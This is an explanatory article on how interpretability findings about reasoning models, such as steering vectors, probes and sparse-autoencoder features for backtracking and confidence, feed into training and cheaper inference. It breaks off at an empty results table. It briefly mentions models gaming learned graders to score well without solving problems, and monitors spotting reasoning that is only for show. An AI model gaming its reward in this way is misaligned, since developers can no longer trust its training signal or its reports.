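# How interpretability research on reasoning models feeds back into their efficiency and training

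## Reasoning models, how they are trained, and how researchers look inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that has been further trained to write out long working before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach well known in 2024 and 2025, and by 2026 the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families all included reasoning models. Interpretability is the study of which of a model's internal numbers carry which information, and which parts of its computation produce a given behaviour. Much of this work has scientific or safety aims, but since 2025 researchers have used several findings about how models reason in methods that make them cheaper to run or better at mathematics.

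### Long traces and what they cost

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for correct final answers and for putting its working and answer in the right format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, although DeepSeek did not reward length. It also began to check its work and try alternatives. While solving an algebra problem, one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the derivation. Abandoning or revising a line of reasoning in this way is called backtracking.

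Writing more text helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it needs more tokens to do more computation on a hard problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning models use about as many layers as the models they started from. This suggests that the improvement comes from the longer text rather than from deeper processing of each token.

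Longer reasoning takes more computation and memory, because every token requires another pass through the network and adds to the key-value cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten difficult mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) analyzed 151 benchmark runs and found that reasoning often accounts for most of the cost of an answer.

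A good part of the text that reasoning models generate does little to improve their answers. DeepSeek's model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has an effort setting from 1 to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 lifted average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with roughly 2.5 times the output. But settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens of the maximum setting. When Wani and colleagues compared the two highest settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of hard science questions, the higher one gained 0.3 percentage points. In some other cases, extra thinking lowered accuracy. On two older mathematics benchmarks, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) puts saturation at a budget of only 256 thinking tokens. Reasoning that continues after further text has stopped improving the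 answer is usually called overthinking, and DeepSeek listed it among R1's limitations from the start, especially on simple questions.

### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or compiles the code written for a coding problem and runs test cases.

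Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example traces. Hu and colleagues trace this practice to DeepSeek's experience that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly formatted text in a mixture of languages. DeepSeek also trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate R1's reasoning. A lot of interpretability work by outside researchers uses these distilled models, so its findings may not all apply to the largest systems.

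*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the workhorse of this kind of training. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward to expect at each point in an answer. GRPO gets its baseline from other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of $G$ answers, the check gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the answer's advantage is

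$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, identifies this as a problem with questions that are too easy or too hard.

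The update itself works token by token. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. Training tries to increase the average, over tokens and answers, of

$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability very much in one update. GRPO as first published also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, though many implementations leave that penalty out.

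The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ has no token index, so every token of an answer receives the same value. In a correct trace of 4,200 tokens, the sentence containing the key step gets +1.73, and so does a false start that the model abandoned. In a failed trace, a long run of sound algebra gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that made the answer wrong. Deciding how much of the reward each token or step deserves is called credit assignment, and *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, lists it among GRPO's main limitations. The errors should partly average out over many samples, which is presumably why the method works as well as it does, but generating those samples costs money.

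One remedy is to score every step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model does the grading. For R1, however, DeepSeek stopped using learned graders on reasoning tasks, because a model under large-scale training tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem, and because retraining the grader takes a lot of computation. Several later methods instead estimate each step's credit from the model's own attention, its uncertainty about the next token, or how its final answer changes when one step changes.

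Developers have been slow to replace the simple scheme. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still reports using GRPO to train specialist models, whose skills are merged into one model at a later stage, and V4.1-Flash still learned from comparisons within groups of answers. DeepSeek credits essentially all of V4.1-Flash's gains from this phase to better tasks and training environments, and calls its optimization procedure unremarkable. A cleverer algorithm would therefore have to improve on what a simple one can achieve with better tasks and environments.

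### Layers, activations and attention heads

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. The model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers, so a trace of 4,200 tokens produces about 200,000 activations.

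Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has a number of attention heads that work side by side. For every token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

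Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $M$ blocks attention to later tokens. The softmax makes the weights in each row add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the value vectors under these weights. The table $A$, or attention map, records how much each token drew on each earlier one. With 40 heads in each of 48 layers, the model studied in *Thought Anchors* produces 1,920 such maps for each trace. A high weight does not prove that the earlier token affected the output, although attention weights are easy to mistake for explanations.

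Activations are harder to read because a single number in the vector usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way. The strong form, that all concepts do, is false for at least some models.

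### The basic tools

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts some fact from it. A linear probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ is the activation, $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* uses probes on activations from early in a trace to predict whether the reasoning will ever reach a conclusion. A successful probe shows that a simple rule can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it, because a probe detects correlations.

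To test for use, researchers can intervene. The most common way is to add a steering vector to the activations while the model writes. The usual recipe, difference in means, needs one set of examples $D_+$ that show a behaviour and another set $D_-$ for comparison:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied it to behaviours such as backtracking. Distilled R1 models worked through 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages where each behaviour occurred. For $D_+$, the researchers averaged the activations over those passages and the token just before each one, where the turn towards the behaviour should be visible. $D_-$ was the whole dataset. Adding the resulting vector made the behaviour more frequent and subtracting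 it made the behaviour rarer, which is causal evidence that a probe cannot give.

Both methods require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the approach as probing turned around. It is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few of them in use at a time:

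$$a \approx \sum_i w_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } w_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and $w_i$ measures how strongly it is present. Researchers inspect the text on which a direction is active and try to name it. The reconstructed activations lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The directions also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, so a concept that matters for some practical purpose may have no direction of its own.

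Activation patching serves to find where in the network a behaviour arises. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a single activation with its counterpart from a second input that differs in one respect, and measures the change in the output:

$$\Delta L = L(x \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - L(x)$$

A large change marks that place as important. Testing every layer and token separately is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the same change from the gradient as $(a_{\text{patch}} - a) \cdot \partial L / \partial a$. Venhoff and colleagues used this estimate to choose which layer to steer.

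Resampling, by contrast, is a black-box interpretability method, meaning one that uses only a model's text, rewards or output probabilities. This distinction matters when assessing how much was gained by looking inside a model. Bogdan and colleagues cut a trace off just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it reached when the sentence stayed in. If the answers shift, the sentence mattered. An average trace of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations. If a typical continuation is half the length of the trace, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to analyze a trace of 4,200 tokens. *Thought Branches* (2025) also reports that an idea the researcher removes often comes back a few sentences later.

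### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is an advance in what AI systems can do, or in how efficiently they do it, that results from research done for understanding or safety. Findings about reasoning are plausible sources of spillover because the same finding can serve both safety and efficiency. Sharkey and colleagues list both monitoring a model for signs of dangerous thinking and improving its inference and training as goals for the field. Suppose a probe can detect halfway through a trace that the model has settled on its answer. An overseer could use it to spot traces whose remaining argument is only for show, and a company could use it to stop the model early and save money on tokens. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned a finding into a training method in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*. They identified tokens that later text keeps attending to, then gave those tokens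 extra credit during reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much interpretability contributes in such cases, since a simple length penalty, which DeepSeek already uses, also shortens traces. It is also not obvious that research on reasoning advances capabilities more than other interpretability research does.

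## Internal directions for backtracking, uncertainty and confidence

Much of the work on directions for reasoning behaviours follows the method of Venhoff and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their 500 tasks, spread over ten categories such as mathematical logic, lateral thinking and causal reasoning. GPT-4o labelled the passages of each trace as restating the task, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. On 100 of the tasks, distilled R1 models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, against 14.4 for ordinary models. They devoted larger shares of them to backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples, and about the same share to deduction. The researchers therefore left out deduction and restating, and looked for directions for the other four.

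For each behaviour, the researchers computed a mean-difference vector at every layer and rescaled it to the length of the average activation at that layer. To choose a layer, they used attribution patching to estimate how much the vector would change the next-token probabilities just before a labelled passage. The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers. They were also high in the first few layers of the Llama model, but the researchers ignored those layers because the vectors there resembled the embeddings of particular words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

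They then steered the models on 50 new tasks, and the share of tokens that showed each behaviour moved in the intended direction. The test stopped every response at 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the average trace in *Thought Anchors*, and GPT-4o mislabelled some passages. The test also measured how often a behaviour occurred but not whether the backtracking helped, so a vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often might score well.

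### A direction the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied activations from before the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model backtracks, to see whether something deeper than the word was involved. They took these activations from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking passage, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. At layer 10, vectors from this window steered the model better than vectors from the passage itself.

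They also ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same traces and computed a vector from its activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

A technique called the logit lens can check whether the vector simply promotes words like "Wait". It applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to find out which words that vector promotes. The base model's layer-10 vector did not promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, and they steered less well.

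So the behaviour seems to come partly from a signal that the base model already had. Perhaps the base model detects that a line of argument has become doubtful but has not learned to change course in response, and fine-tuning connects the two. The evidence comes from one small model that learned to reason by imitating R1's traces, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning works the same way. It also doesn't show that the base model would produce the signal while solving problems on its own, because it was reading text written by a reasoning model.

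The measurements are also rough. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by these keywords as backtracking when the model was not steered, and 48% under strong steering. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%. Still, some of the extra "waits" that steering produces may not lead to any change of course.

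### The value axis

In the models Venhoff and colleagues studied, the vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed in moderately similar directions. One possible reason is that both depend on the model's estimate of how well its attempt will go. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B. They borrowed the word "value" from reinforcement learning, where it means the reward an agent can expect from its current position.

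Their direction comes from 300 synthetic guessing games. A player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and hears only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, so that the player discovers the criterion at a chosen point between the second and sixth paragraphs. Qwen then processes the transcript. The researchers take the first paragraph after the discovery, when the player knows the rule, and compare the tokens after the dash with the tokens before it:

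$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T^c_{\text{post}}|}\sum_{t \in T^c_{\text{post}}} h_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|T^c_{\text{pre}}|}\sum_{t \in T^c_{\text{pre}}} h_t\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of games, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $T^c_{\text{pre}}$ and $T^c_{\text{post}}$ are the tokens before and after the one that meets the criterion. Success becomes assured at that token, so the difference should capture a rise in expected reward.

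The axis separated "before" tokens from "after" tokens on 25 criteria that weren't used to build it, with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. AUROC is the chance that a random "after" token scores higher than a random "before" token, so guessing would give 0.5. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position might pass the same test. This makes the result weaker evidence than results from other kinds of task.

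The researchers generated ten solutions to each of 455 AIME problems. Of these 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained at least one phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These solutions scored lower on the axis than the rest, even at matching points in the text, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase appeared. Steering at layer 21 had the effects one would expect if the axis measured confidence. Steering towards high value reduced the share of solutions with backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it. High value also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct, and less likely to when asked whether it would turn out incorrect, so the vector was not just promoting the word "yes".

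On 225 programming problems, steering towards high value gave shorter code with fewer comments, while steering towards low value gave long, rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as confidence too, but the axis may partly measure how much text the model has left to write. Some of the highest-scoring prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, were requests for only a single value in a fixed format. The words that the axis promotes under the logit lens are also mixed, and include Chinese phrases for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but also "omission", "again" and fragments of names. The researchers acknowledge that the way they built the axis may have picked up features specific to the games.

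*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of a link between confidence and backtracking. It found that a direction fitted to a model's stated confidence also shifts backtracking, whereas a direction fitted to backtracking barely shifts stated confidence.

### From a signal to the word "Wait"

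In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to trace how a direction in the middle of the network becomes a word in the output. They studied a distilled R1 model with 28 layers and a Qwen3 thinking model with 36. The experiment began with pairs of prompts for 200 school mathematics problems, with one prompt asking for detailed reasoning and the other for concise reasoning. The activations for the two prompts separated clearly from layer 8 in the first model and layer 11 in the second. By layers 15 and 22, the difference between them decoded to words such as "detailed" and "extensive" in one direction, and "concise" and "shorter" in the other.

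Next they examined the activations just before the models wrote "Wait", at 535 places in the first model and 1,553 in the second. Three stages emerged:

| Stage | Distilled R1, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3 thinking model, 4 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal for how much to think | layers 8–15 | layers 11–22 |
| Competition between words like "but" and words like "so" | layers 16–21 | layers 23–27 |
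| "Wait" and similar words become likely | layers 22–27 | layers 28–35 |

Steering the first stage also affected the other two. Steering towards detailed thinking moved probability from "so" to "but" in the second stage and made "Wait" more likely in the third. The pattern also held for "Hmm" and for medical questions. Steering other groups of layers gave less control over the length of the reasoning, and steering any layers too strongly could make the text collapse.

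This fits Ward and colleagues' result, in which an early vector steers well without promoting "Wait" directly. But the second and third stages are less distinct than the table suggests, because some words, including "But" and "Wait", appear in both stages' lists. Du and colleagues also intervened only at the start of the chain, through the prompt or the first-stage layers. Showing that the competition between "but" and "so" is a necessary link would require holding it fixed and checking whether the early intervention still changed the chance of "Wait". A direction built from requests for detail may also control length in general, and increase backtracking only because longer answers contain more of it.

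### Features from sparse autoencoders

Although a sparse autoencoder needs no behaviour chosen in advance, researchers still have to choose among its tens of thousands of features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the distilled Llama model. They picked ten words typical of R1's reasoning and scored every feature by how much it responds near them:

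$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the feature's average activation, $D_R$ contains the tokens in a small window around the ten words, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens. $H_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the feature responds evenly to all ten words, and $\alpha$, here 0.7, sets how much this evenness matters. The researchers read through examples for the 200 best features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

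On a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point when amplified, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and 8 lowered it by more. The best result on AIME 2024 was 66.7%, up from 53.3%, a gain of four problems on a 30-problem test.

Galichin and colleagues also report that their features exist only in the reasoning model, which seems to contradict Ward and colleagues. The two groups may have studied different parts of the process. Galichin and colleagues' features come from layer 19 of 32, in the few tokens around the reasoning words, whereas Ward and colleagues' vector comes from layer 10, about a sentence earlier.

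Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found both features that a reasoning model shared with the model it was fine-tuned from and features that only the reasoning model had. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, and estimated how much each of its 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait". Many of the most influential features were shared. But a good number of the 50 features that lowered the probability most belonged to the reasoning model alone, so fine-tuning seems to add features that suppress "wait" as well as features that promote it. On one example problem, steering with suppressing features made the model start again, express uncertainty or wrap up. Many promoting features just made it repeat "WaitWait". In a test on 100 mathematics problems, steering with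 three suppressing features left accuracy near its starting level of 81%, while a promoting one cut it to 61%.

The most sceptical study is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026). For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. For the distilled Llama model, tested with Galichin and colleagues' own autoencoder, the figure was 77% on one dataset and 59% on the other. None of the 248 non-responding features they examined further passed a second test, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

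Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose reasoning text has a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along a single direction. Suppose the reasoning itself also has strength 1, but varies so much that it spreads over 100 directions, with about 0.1 on each. In the simplest case, a sparsity penalty subtracts a constant from the strength along each direction and sets any strength below that constant to zero. If the constant is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and nearly all of the reasoning disappears.

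Their standard is strict, and I suspect few features for any complicated behaviour would pass it.

Their tests do not rule out that information about reasoning is also spread over many features at once. But the result weakens any argument that a feature is part of the reasoning because it is active during reasoning.

### Whether the model uses what steering changes

Steering seems to offer a way past this problem because it shows that a direction has an effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a steering vector as a control handle. An effect alone doesn't establish that the model itself represents the concept and computes with it. That claim needs further evidence, for example that the direction works on new kinds of input and combines sensibly with the rest of the computation.

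Ward and colleagues' direction reliably steers the model toward backtracking but predicts backtracking poorly. It is present to some degree almost everywhere in the traces, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or carries on when it is present. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often while the text stayed coherent, though the effect was much smaller. The researchers suggest that their direction is one of several triggers. Averaging over different triggers could also make steering unreliable, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that mean-difference steering works best when the individual differences being averaged point the same way.

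The strength of the steering also matters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case where the model clearly uses the edited value. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then flipped that state in the activations without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed the flipped state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits elsewhere in the activations. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

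Ordinary steering vectors behaved differently. Shih and colleagues tested one that makes a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and one that makes a Llama model translate into Spanish. They compared each vector's gain with the gain from copying in a correct run's activations at every remaining layer. The vectors achieved 54% and 82% of that gain, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference in activations between a correct run and a failed one. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they achieved 0.7% and 1.7%. In the Qwen model, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. Both cases were hand-picked, and neither involved reasoning behaviours. The natural signal could also be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case a single edit would miss it.

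The same worry applies to backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors are as long as an average activation, and Troitskii and colleagues used pushes of half to one and a half times the activation's length. Ward and colleagues' vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The confidence direction is less of a concern, because Cheng and colleagues could shift the chance of backtracking by adding the plain difference between their high-confidence and low-confidence averages.

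The value axis has the best evidence of natural use. The value falls before backtracking even without steering, and pushing it down causes backtracking. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word then scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, 20 of these models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they do when steered towards high value. Other words did not have this effect. Here the models' own processing raised the value without steering, although the training may also have changed the code in some other way.

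A more direct test would remove only the part of each activation that lies along a direction, then measure how much ordinary backtracking remains. For Ward and colleagues' direction, a good deal would probably remain, given how often the model backtracks without it. This may not matter to a developer who only wants shorter traces, because steering along a direction can be useful even if the model never uses that direction on its own. But a probe used to decide when to stop the model needs a signal that is present without steering, and a vector that steers well can be useless for that.

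## Steering activations to shorten or improve reasoning

Cheng and colleagues used their confidence direction to turn a finding about reasoning traces into a saving in tokens. They sampled traces from three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled R1) on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. In each trace they marked the sentences where the model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. The model gave only one distinct answer in about 87% of traces, but across all traces it proposed an answer about eight times on average. Even traces with only one distinct answer averaged between 4.7 and 8.6 proposals, depending on the model.

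To build the confidence direction, the researchers appended an unfinished sentence to each proposal in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then compared the activations for high and low ratings. They built their direction for backtracking, which they call the commitment direction, by comparing final proposals with earlier ones. In Qwen 3, the probability that the next word was "Wait" or something similar differed by about 0.64 between steering forward and backward along either direction. Stated confidence moved by 4.3 points under the confidence direction but only 1.2 under the commitment direction.

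Judging by the logit lens, this is probably because the commitment direction acts on the choice of the next word and has little effect on the model's assessment of its answer. In Olmo 3, the commitment direction promotes "But" at one end and the start of the marker that closes the reasoning at the other. The confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other.

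When the researchers began steering at one of the earlier proposals, the rest of the trace shrank by 1,323 tokens on average, with little change in accuracy. In ordinary use nobody has marked the proposals in advance. So they also steered from the first token, at a tenth of full strength, and tried a version that waited for 5,000 tokens:

| Model | Steering from the first token | Steering after 5,000 tokens |
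| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | length −15.2%, accuracy −2.3 points | length −7.1%, accuracy −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 | length −8.4%, accuracy −0.4 | length −3.0%, accuracy +0.4 |
| Distilled R1 | length −20.0%, accuracy −1.2 | length −10.4%, accuracy −0.7 |

Waiting to start steering recovered most of the lost accuracy for Olmo 3 and all of it for Qwen 3, but less than half for distilled R1. It also eliminated about half of the saving or more, partly because many traces on easier questions end before the steering starts. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Qwen 3 averages only 3,904 tokens.

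Early steering probably hurts because a model spends the first part of a trace exploring the problem and choosing an approach. If steering raises its confidence at that stage, it may build the rest of the trace on a bad approach that it would otherwise have abandoned. On an easy question the first approach usually works, so committing to it early does less harm. Olmo 3's results on AIME 2026 fit this explanation, since its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with early steering but only to 79.2% with delayed steering. Distilled R1's results don't fit, since its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with early steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, five points is a difference of six answers, so neither result means much alone. Cheng and colleagues did not tune the strength or the delay, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

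### Where the vectors come from

Most methods that aim at practical savings use a difference in means, and they differ in which activations they compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, split traces from 1,000 mathematics problems at the paragraph breaks and sorted the paragraphs with keyword rules. A paragraph that starts with "Wait" or contains "let me check" counts as reflection, one with "Alternatively" or "another approach" as transition, and everything else as execution. The vector is

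$$S = \bar{H}_{E} - \bar{H}_{RT}$$

where $\bar{H}_E$ is the average activation at the paragraph break for execution paragraphs and $\bar{H}_{RT}$ is the average for the other two kinds. While the model writes, SEAL adds $S$ at every paragraph break, which is where the model is about to choose how the next paragraph begins.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) describes two methods related to this approach. Activation-Steered Compression uses the average difference between activations on long and short chains of thought as its vector, so it needs no labels for individual paragraphs. To remove noise, Manifold Steering projects a reflection direction onto a low-dimensional subspace that the model's activations occupy. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) says that this projection also limits the loss of performance.

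The choice of examples also adds noise, because a model that backtracks at one point in a sample may not backtrack there when sampled again. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore builds its steering vector only from points where the model repeats the behaviour with high probability when resampled.

Even with a cleaner average, the mean difference between reflective passages and others may include signals that the model needs for reasoning in general, because the passages also differ in position and content. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the main directions in which the activations vary, then removes the part that points along the average activation of all the labelled reasoning tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the full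 method cut the tokens used by Qwen3-30B-A3B by 20.9% and left accuracy at 70.7%. Without the second step, it cut tokens by 43.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%.

Vitenko's own method, VERS, builds its vector by editing text descriptions of activations. The descriptions come from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. In a single trace by Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found 35 places where the model was about to express doubt. The description of each activation ended with a prediction of what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the model continues the solution, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the 35 differences to get the vector. Vectors from more traces pointed in almost the same direction and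 worked about equally well.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, VERS cut token use by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. An ordinary difference-in-means vector cut token use by 20.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points. Vitenko did not test whether the edited descriptions used in VERS had to come from real activations, and a vector built from two handwritten sentences might work as well.

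### When to steer, and how hard

SEAL and VERS push at every paragraph break, although VERS leaves the first 256 tokens alone. Neither checks whether the model is about to waste effort or catch a mistake. A method called ReBalance, which Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, introduced, tries to tell the two apart by tracking the model's confidence in each step $s$:

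$$c_s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t \in T_s} \ln p_t^{\max}\right)$$

Here $T_s$ is the set of tokens in the step and $p_t^{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token at position $t$. ReBalance treats low confidence that varies a lot from step to step as a sign of overthinking, and steady, high confidence as a sign of underthinking, in which the model settles on an answer too soon. The steering vector points from the average activation of underthinking steps to that of overthinking steps. ReBalance subtracts this vector when confidence is below a threshold, which encourages the model to commit, and adds it when confidence is above the threshold, which encourages the model to explore.

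In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model must find the real values of $x$ for which $x^4 + 4x^2$ lies between −4 and 21. Without steering, it confirmed that zero belongs in the solution, then kept testing other values and used 1,659 tokens. With an earlier method for suppressing reflection, it stopped after 534 tokens and wrongly left out zero. With ReBalance, it checked zero once and answered correctly in 875 tokens. Li and colleagues report shorter output and higher accuracy across four models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. ReBalance uses output probabilities to decide when to steer, and looks inside the model only to get the steering vector.

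*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) finds that efficient reasoning steps occupy a compact region of activation space. Its method moves an activation back towards that region when it falls outside it.

Reflection Steering adjusts the size of the push to what is already there. For a unit direction $d$ and activation $h$, it computes

$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\, d\, d^{\top} h$$

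The product $d^{\top}h$ measures the activation's component along the direction. Hu and colleagues usually set $\alpha = 0.7$, which removes 30% of that component. The method leaves an activation with no reflection signal unchanged, whereas a fixed shift would still change it. When they replaced the projection with a fixed shift at the same layers, traces on GPQA-Diamond became 27.8% longer.

### How much the methods save

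The figures below come from Chen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Vitenko. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
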